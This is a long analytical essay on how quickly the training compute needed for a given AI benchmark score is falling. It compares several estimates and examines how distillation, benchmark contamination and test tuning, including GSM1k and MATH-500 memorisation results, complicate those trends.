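Scher checks the trend by comparing two open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, plus 10% for later training, its training took 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and its training took an estimated 7.8 × 10²³ operations, 11 times fewer. If the training compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an 11-fold saving should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend.

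The size of the improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 depends on which versions one compares. The base models, before any training to follow instructions or reason, score nearly the same, which supports an 11-fold reduction in compute at equal scores. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scores far higher than the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5, but this further gain comes from later training and from letting the model write out long chains of reasoning.

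Because of those chains, the Qwen3 model writes about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for Qwen2.5. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model, at a cheap provider's price, and $3.40 on the older one. The newer model was therefore 11 times cheaper to train but about 11 times more expensive to run on these tests. At Alibaba's own price, running them on the newer model would cost $151.

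Scher and Shah disagreed about whether this matters. Scher regards reasoning as an ordinary algorithmic improvement and points out that running costs are small compared with the budgets of many malicious actors. In one study he cites, using language models to develop a working cyberattack cost about $24. Shah answered that models are still far from being able to do anything catastrophic. He expects running costs to matter for the harder tasks on which models are only now becoming useful, so training compute alone no longer measures the cost of a capability.

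Both models' scores come from published tests, so the comparison cannot separate real progress from inflated scores. Inflation could make the saving look larger or smaller than it was. Researchers have found signs that Qwen2.5, the older model, had seen published mathematics questions during training, and an inflated score for that model would make the saving look smaller.

### The forecast for September 2026

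DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would need about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth as much.

The date has passed, but the published index scores cannot show whether the prediction came true, because the scale has changed. Taken literally, the prediction had little chance, since the best model of any size in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored only 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But by then version 4.0 of the index had replaced three older tests with harder ones, and The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the tests and their weights again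 to emphasise agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps.

A fair check would use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new scale. On version 4.0 it was at most 42, the highest score of any open-weight model according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Much smaller models have probably passed that level since. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

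But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B runs all its parameters for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 did, its training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and above the top of Scher's interval. His central figure is enough to train a model of this size on only 1.2 trillion tokens. Some smaller model may have met the forecast. To find out, someone would have to run recent small models on the ten original tests and estimate their compute, and developers have now had access to those tests for another year.

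### A slower estimate from the frontier

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put the yearly fall in training compute at a factor of 6. They first combine 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assume that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + q

where k is the gain from more compute and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes within a family, such as Llama 2, because the developer trained all of them with the same recipe. This gives an average k of 0.168. Among the models that set capability records, q rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

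The result is sensitive to k. The factor is 5 using k from the first Llama family, 4 using k from Llama 2 and 20 using k from Llama 3.1, and the overall range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is so low for Llama 3.1. Larger score inflation in small models would lower k by narrowing the measured gap between the small and large models in a family. Other differences in how Meta trained the models could also lower it.

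Scher criticises this method because it uses only twelve models from three families. Ho and colleagues also tried a method very close to Scher's and got rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They consider that method unreliable and report its results only in an appendix. Their median is much closer to Scher's 16 than their main estimate is, so a good part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

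They also looked for signs that developers tune models to benchmarks. They split the benchmarks published since 2024 into two groups, nine with a score reported by a leading developer and ten without, and estimated every model's capability from each group. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with reported scores. The difference is not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22), because random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

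But with k at 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so even a gap too small for this test to establish could matter. The test also averages over all models. The gap would distort the trend if it were wider for small models or growing over time, and Ho and colleagues do not report whether either is true.

### Mertens and colleagues on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use only one benchmark, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, but many more models: 809, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with reasoning models excluded. They explain each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attribute the rest to the individual model.

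Progress shared by all developers amounts to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. But the factor had already reached nearly 8 by the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress over the second half of the sample.

Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft needs about a sixtieth of the compute that a small developer needs to reach the same score, and Nvidia does equally well. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage "secret sauce" and list good datasets, fine-tuning and teacher models among its possible causes. Their regression can't distinguish these from tuning to the benchmark, and they do not check for contamination. The gap in efficiency between a developer's better and worse models widens from 41 times to 186 times on a set of hard mathematics problems, which they take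 as a sign that some developers targeted mathematics.

The compute estimates make tuning look even more efficient. Most of the models are modified versions of about 211 base models, and where the developer did not publish the size of the training data, the estimates use the base model's. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an existing model on multiple-choice questions and raises its score therefore appears to have found a more efficient way to train a model from scratch.

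They also track the least training compute used to reach a low fixed score, 15% after an adjustment for guessing. Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ operations for Google's Flan UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

### Whose compute to count

The 50-fold fall depends on leaving out the compute used to train Minitron's teacher. Minitron needs little training of its own because it starts from this larger model. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10²¹·⁴ operations are enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, while Meta trained even the first Llama models on 1.4 trillion. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes one 4-billion-parameter Minitron as a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Nvidia pruned, removing parts of the network, and then distilled. Training Llama-3.1-8B on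 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than five times as many as training Flan UL2. If the Minitron in the data had a similar teacher, including the teacher's training would turn the 50-fold fall into a rise.

Whether to include the teacher's compute depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose the first model to reach a score takes 100 units of compute to train. Using this model to write training data takes 1 unit, and a student trained on the data for 2 units reaches the same score. The model serves as the teacher for ten such students.

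| Compute counted for one student | Units | Fall from 100 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own training | 2 | 50 times | What does a follower need if the teacher's outputs are free? |
| also the writing of its data | 3 | 33 times | What does a follower need if it has to produce those outputs? |
| also a tenth of the teacher's training | 13 | 8 times | What does each student cost when ten share the teacher? |
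| also all of the teacher's training | 103 | none | What does this route cost a developer that starts with no model? |

Scher counts only the compute used to train the student, because he wants to know how quickly others can catch up once a capability exists, and by then a teacher exists too. He sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models, since developers will use existing models to train new ones. But his estimate assumes access to a teacher, and he mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A developer without access to a teacher would need more compute than the trend implies.

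Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because they want to measure how capability depends on the compute used in a model's own final training run. Leaving them out suits forecasts of the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to distill from. For example, if growth in computing power stopped, distilled models could catch up quickly with the best models while the best models improved slowly.

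Excluding distilled models changes Ho and colleagues' result very little. The yearly fall is a factor of 6 without them and 5 with them. One likely reason is that the estimate follows models that set capability records, and few of those are small distilled models. Another is that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

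### Capability per parameter

The "densing law" of Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, concerns model size instead of training compute. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

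The researchers trained small reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and measured how the error on test answers shrinks as models grow. They then used larger, finished models to relate that error to benchmark scores. Together, the two relationships predict the score of a reference model of any size. A model's effective size is the size at which the predicted score equals the model's actual score. The reference models are much smaller than most of the 29 models assessed, so the effective sizes rely on extrapolation.

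On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density among models doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. The first Llama models had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data. Higher density therefore does not necessarily mean less training compute, because a model a tenth the size trained on ten times as many tokens takes the same number of operations to train.

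In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks and that contamination may bias the paper's results, but they leave checking this with newly written tests to future work. As a partial precaution, they assess only base models, because the data for later training stages may resemble the test questions. They concede that many developers now also include such data in pre-training.

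They also find that most pruned and distilled models have a lower density than the models they came from. Of the about six they compare, only Gemma-2-9B has a higher density. This is only weak evidence against Steven Byrnes's suggestion that distillation is the main cause of falling costs. For Byrnes to be right, a distilled model must beat an undistilled model of the same size, but Xiao and colleagues compare distilled models with the larger models they came from. They also suspect that the developers did not train the compressed models for long enough.

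Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested the densing law on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as when a little-known institution was founded or what a rarely cited researcher works on. A model has to store such answers because it cannot work them out by reasoning. If the densing law held for these facts, accuracy at a fixed model size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even if that rise is real, knowledge per parameter would double only about every three years instead of every few months.

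The way Li selected questions somewhat favours large models. Li dropped any question that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong, which strengthens the link between size and score. This filtering does not explain why newer models do no better than older ones of the same size.

Li accepts that reasoning and instruction-following fit into ever fewer parameters. A small model can therefore genuinely match a large one on a reasoning benchmark and still store far fewer facts. Li cites research estimating that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B and Llama 3.1-405B both score 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, but at that rate EXAONE can hold at most about 0.6 gigabytes of facts, while Llama can hold at least 100.

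## What a small model learns from a larger one

A small model that matches a large one on a reasoning test may reason about as well as the large one, or it may mostly have learned that kind of test. For a distilled model, which of these is true depends heavily on how much of the teacher model's output it was trained on and which prompts the teacher answered.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

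Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name and the classic form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their networks classified images and speech sounds by scoring every possible answer and converting the scores into probabilities. In distillation, a small "student" network is trained on the probabilities produced by a larger "teacher". If an image shows a 2, the correct label identifies it only as a 2, but the teacher's probabilities also show that this 2 looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7. This extra information helps the student classify images it has not seen.

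A well-trained teacher is so confident, though, that the smaller probabilities barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a "temperature" T before converting them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of answer i. A temperature of 1 gives the usual probabilities. Here is an invented example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
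|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.7% | 68% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |

Training then adjusts the student to reduce the following loss:

loss = T² · H(p, q) + w · H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student, y is the correct label, and q₁ are the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy. For a fixed a, it is smallest when b equals a. The weight w sets how much the correct label counts, and a low weight generally worked best. The factor T² keeps a higher temperature from weakening the first term relative to the second.

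In one experiment, a small network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits made 146 errors on the test set, while a large one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74.

A language model does the same kind of classification at every step, with the possible next tokens as the answers. A company that distills its own large model can therefore use this method directly, but an outsider who pays to use a commercial model usually gets only its text.

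### Learning from answers and from written reasoning

The text alone is enough for a simpler method. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to write the same answers. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) give the loss in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, prompt)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's text. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's text treated as correct. The student learns which token the teacher wrote at each step, but not which other tokens the teacher considered likely.

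If the teacher is a reasoning model, the text can also include the steps that led to the answer. The loss function stays the same, but the student has far more to learn from. For a competition problem whose answer is 12, the answer alone gives the student one or two tokens and doesn't show how to reach it, while the teacher's full reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. Developers often have the teacher attempt each problem several times and keep only the attempts that reach the right answer.

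### How the choice of prompts decides what transfers

Training corrects the student only on the prompts in its training data. Its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well that training generalises and on what the student could already do. Hinton and colleagues tested generalisation by removing every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that 3 was an unlikely answer. After they raised its tendency to answer 3, it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

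When the student was trained only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction. So a skill can transfer to cases the prompts leave out, but it transfers less well when they leave out more. Hinton and colleagues chose both corrections by looking at the test results. A developer who doesn't know what is missing can't do that. A language model that learns only from text gets less information from each token than this student got from each image, so it probably depends more on the choice of prompts.

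Training on prompts that resemble benchmark questions should therefore raise benchmark scores more than performance on other work. A developer may choose such prompts on purpose, but even one who doesn't will tend to use them when distilling from written reasoning. To keep only correct reasoning, the developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming puzzles. Benchmark designers also look for such problems because a program can grade them. Tasks such as advising a client or planning a project have no answer key, so they are harder to include in training data or benchmarks.

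Benchmark questions can also end up among the prompts by accident. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student model on most of a published set of written reasoning and held back the rest. The student chose its words with more certainty on questions it had seen in training. Given one seen and one unseen question, a score based on this certainty identified the seen one about 92% of the time. Greater certainty does not necessarily mean more correct answers, and the researchers did not measure how much seeing the questions raised accuracy.

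### The imitation study of 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

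About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method was as well organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed such errors.

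Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on prompts chosen to resemble a particular test. For Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, they took ten real questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers. The peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), adds a test of summarising news articles, scored by word overlap with a reference summary.

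| 13-billion-parameter model | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| after imitating ChatGPT's conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| after imitating ChatGPT on similar prompts | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

This study weakens the case that benchmarks overstate the abilities of distilled models, because the students' weakness showed up on the benchmarks but human raters missed it. It also gives reason not to treat human votes as the true measure when they disagree with benchmarks, as they do in Epoch AI's comparison of small models on LM Arena.

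The students trained on test-like prompts do support the view. With only 6,000 examples, one student closed about two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions. It cannot have learned many of the tested facts from so few examples, so it probably learned what kind of answer scores well. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a student that writes long, chatty answers loses points even when they contain the right fact. This could also explain part of the drop from 20 to 15 after broad imitation. The summarising student's result is somewhat more impressive, since it trained on different texts from those in the test and still closed half the gap.

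Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model trained to imitate ChatGPT could match it across a broad range of tasks only with far more data, and that starting from a better base model would help more. The main distilled models of 2025 used far more data and started from better base models.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six smaller open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models.

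To make the training data, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each reasoning problem several times, and kept only the correct, readable attempts. This gave about 600,000 examples of written reasoning. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. The students were trained on this data two or three times and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

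| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The loss has a term for every token, so the last column is the better guide to what the students practised. Mathematics and programming make up 92% of the tokens. The total is about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

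*DeepSeek-R1* reports the students' results on only five benchmarks, four of them in mathematics or programming, but gives R1's results on twenty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the Qwen students' mathematics scores.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| 7 billion | distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 |
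| 14 billion | distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| 32 billion | distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| R1 (671 billion) | mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 |

The smallest student scores three times as high on AIME 2024 as GPT-4o (9.3), a leading commercial model from May 2024. The gap between student and teacher depends on how hard the benchmark is. The 7-billion-parameter student is within five points of R1 on MATH-500, where most of the models score close to the maximum, but 24 points behind on the harder AIME. In a cost trend based on MATH-500, this student would count as almost equal to R1.

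The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained one on R1's written reasoning and the other directly with reinforcement learning, and the distilled one did much better on AIME. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that distillation also beat DeepSeek's other attempts to train small models directly. The small model evidently had the capacity to solve these problems, but it needed R1's examples to learn how. A longer reinforcement learning run might have closed some of the gap.

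AIME 2024 is a fairly good test of these students because DeepSeek took its mathematics prompts only from competitions held before 2023. The prompts may include many problems from earlier years of AIME, but cannot include any from 2024. However, the Qwen2.5 base models came out after the 2024 competition and their training data could have included its problems, so problems written after the students' release are a better test.

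### Before and after distillation, outside mathematics and code

For *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Sachin Gopal Wani and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo ran three distilled models and three ordinary models of the same sizes on two benchmarks. Only one of the two, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, tests something other than mathematics or code.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
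|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| its student of R1 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 46.7 | 22.5 |
| its student of R1 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| its student of R1-0528, a later version of R1 | 61.1 | 86.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter pair is the clearest comparison because DeepSeek's student started from the Llama model in the row above it. Distillation raised the AIME score from 22.5 to 70.0, closing 83% of the gap to R1's 79.8. It also closed 75% of the gap on GPQA Diamond, even though science and engineering made up only about 1% of the training data. This is the strongest evidence here that distillation transfers a general skill, not just practice on the kind of problem tested. If the student had learned only competition mathematics, its science score should have risen much less. The smaller Llama student closed 58% of the gap on AIME and 45% on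 GPQA Diamond.

There are two reasons for caution. Many GPQA Diamond questions involve physics and chemistry calculations, so they are close to mathematics. The benchmark also dates from 2023. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but it concedes that this misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. This risk of contamination comes from DeepSeek's own data, since any GPQA questions that Llama had already seen should affect both scores.

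The Qwen3 pair is at most a weak counterexample. Distillation raised the AIME score by ten points and left GPQA Diamond unchanged, as one would expect if the student learned only mathematics. But the gain on AIME is only three of its 30 problems. The comparison is also probably between two distilled models, because the ordinary Qwen3 8B is already a reasoning model and Zhang and colleagues list the Qwen3 models among those built with reasoning distillation.

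Wani and colleagues tested all six models themselves, which strengthens the evidence that students do better on GPQA and AIME, but two benchmarks cannot show how far the gain extends. They chose these two partly because many developers report scores on them, but developers also have the most reason to tune their models to such tests. Supporting the researchers' claim that distilled small models "retain a high degree of general intelligence" would require tests of many other kinds of work.

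DeepSeek's own results show that models with similar scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, the two benchmarks in the Lenovo study, can differ widely on other tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, only on reasoning problems. R1 started from the same base model, but DeepSeek also trained it on instructions, writing and software engineering. The two models score almost the same on AIME 2024 (77.9 and 79.8), and R1-Zero is slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond. But on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, R1-Zero scores 12.2 and R1 scores 53.3. On a test of following instructions about the form of an answer, they score 46.6 and 83.3.

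Neither of these models is small or distilled. The models distilled from R1 were also trained on some general tasks, so their gaps are probably narrower than R1-Zero's.

Wani and colleagues also calculate that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary one. That figure leaves out most of the student's training, because the student starts from a base model that another company has already trained. It is useful only to someone who can get that base model for free. Their estimate of the compute for distillation also looks too low. For R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, they estimate 610 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, including the time to generate the training data. DeepSeek reports 5,000 hours on a similar chip for generating the data alone. Part of the difference is that Wani and colleagues assume 750 tokens per example, while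 DeepSeek's data averages 5,355.

### Factual recall

Closed-book tests measure the facts a model has stored, because it must answer without documents or a search engine. SimpleQA is a closed-book test of short questions about little-known facts. DeepSeek tested several models on SimpleQA and on reasoning benchmarks. FRAMES, in the last column, measures how well a model answers questions from long documents.

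| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 | 7.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 38.2 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 24.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 30.1 | 82.5 |

OpenAI sold o1-mini as a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. It beats GPT-4o by 54 points on AIME and by 10 on GPQA Diamond, but it answers 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o. In a price trend based on GPQA Diamond, o1-mini would count as a full replacement for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the size of either model or said whether o1-mini is distilled, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size or of distillation. DeepSeek did not report SimpleQA scores for the models distilled from R1.

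Reasoning helps a little with recall. DeepSeek-V3's base model answers 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and R1-Zero, which is the same model after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, answers 30.3%. Those problems were in mathematics, programming, science and logic, so they can't have taught it many of the facts in SimpleQA. It probably became better at recalling facts it had already stored, although the base model may also have scored lower because it wasn't trained to answer questions. A student model that learns to reason could improve in the same way, but only on facts it has already stored.

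Distillation could also add facts directly, if the teacher's answers contained enough of them. Gudibande and colleagues think a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has. They warn that training a model to repeat facts it does not know may teach it to guess. Li finds that newer models recall obscure facts hardly better than older ones of the same size, which fits this view.

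A small model with weak recall may still do just as well on new mathematics problems, so weak recall does not mean its mathematics score is inflated. But such a model cannot replace an older one for every use just by matching it on reasoning. Whether it can replace the older model for a given use depends largely on whether the user can supply the facts. On FRAMES, where the documents contain the facts, o1-mini trails GPT-4o by only 3.6 points, compared with 31 on SimpleQA.

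## Small models on newly written mathematics problems

A model cannot have memorised a problem that nobody had written when it was trained. Researchers therefore give models a fresh test of the same kind as the benchmark and see how far their scores drop:

inflation = drop in score − drop due to harder problems

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 70% on a fresh test, and the fresh problems are hard enough to lower any model's score by 4 points. The benchmark score is then inflated by 6 points.

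Nobody knows exactly how much harder a new test is, but this matters less for cost trends, because inflated scores distort these trends only if the inflation differs between models. If a small model drops 10 points between two tests and a large one drops 4, the small model's score was inflated by about 6 points more, whatever the difference in difficulty. This estimate is approximate because harder problems may lower a weaker model's score more.

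### GSM1k, a copy of an older test

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. OpenAI published it in 2021, so later models may have trained on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. The company Scale AI paid people to write these without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one with a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed.

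People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that had not trained on GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets are similarly difficult, because one of the models, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either.

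The researchers tested 63 models, each with two prompts. The standard prompt contained worked examples from GSM8K, and the alternative contained examples from elsewhere. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
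| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly changed. The standard error of a single drop is a little under 2 points, so most drops of 6 points or more are not due to chance. The largest drops among the 63 will still be partly luck, and several of them shrank with the alternative prompt.

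A cost trend matches models by score, so the fairest comparison is between small and large models with similar GSM8K scores. Seventeen of the models scored between 70% and 83% with the standard prompt. The four with 8 billion parameters or fewer dropped by an average of 4.6 points on the new problems. The other thirteen, which are larger or of undisclosed size, dropped by an average of 0.6. With the alternative prompt, the averages were 3.5 and 0.2. The small models' scores were therefore inflated by about 3 to 4 points more than the others'. In the earlier worked example, 4 points corresponded to a factor of 1.6 in cost. However, this estimate is based on only four small models, two of which are versions of the same one.

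On GSM8K, for example, Phi-2 beat Llama 2 70B, a model with over 25 times as many parameters, by 1.4 points, but on the new problems it trailed by 4 points. That is still a remarkable result for a model of its size, though not quite the match that its GSM8K score suggested. The study did not include Phi 4, which came out later and strongly affects Epoch AI's price lines.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to drop further on the new problems, but the rank correlation was a weak 0.36, and some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd assigned it a fairly low probability but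 had one of the largest drops. The researchers suspect that training on the test task and optimising for benchmark scores also play a part.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

A more direct way to detect memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can complete it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5 models and the MATH-500 benchmark. One question is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

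The next table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40% of a question word for word. It uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which dates from months after these models came out.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
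| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 questions but only 2% of truncated LiveMathBench questions. This gap is hard to explain without contamination. The figures don't show how much contamination inflated the model's scores, because it might have solved many of the memorised problems anyway.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter student built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the student started from a model that could already reproduce the ends of six AIME 2024 problems. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3. The inflation in the two models' scores may therefore partly cancel out in Scher's comparison of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

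In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated the data for distilling a 7-billion-parameter model by adding benchmark questions with a stronger model's solutions. This raised the distilled model's average score over six benchmarks by about 9 points compared with clean distillation.

### Random rewards

The memorisation also cast doubt on several claims about training methods. In early 2025, many researchers reported that reinforcement learning could improve mathematical reasoning with hardly any supervision. Some methods used a single example, others rewarded the model for being confident, and one gave rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models and public mathematics tests, and the methods seldom helped Llama models.

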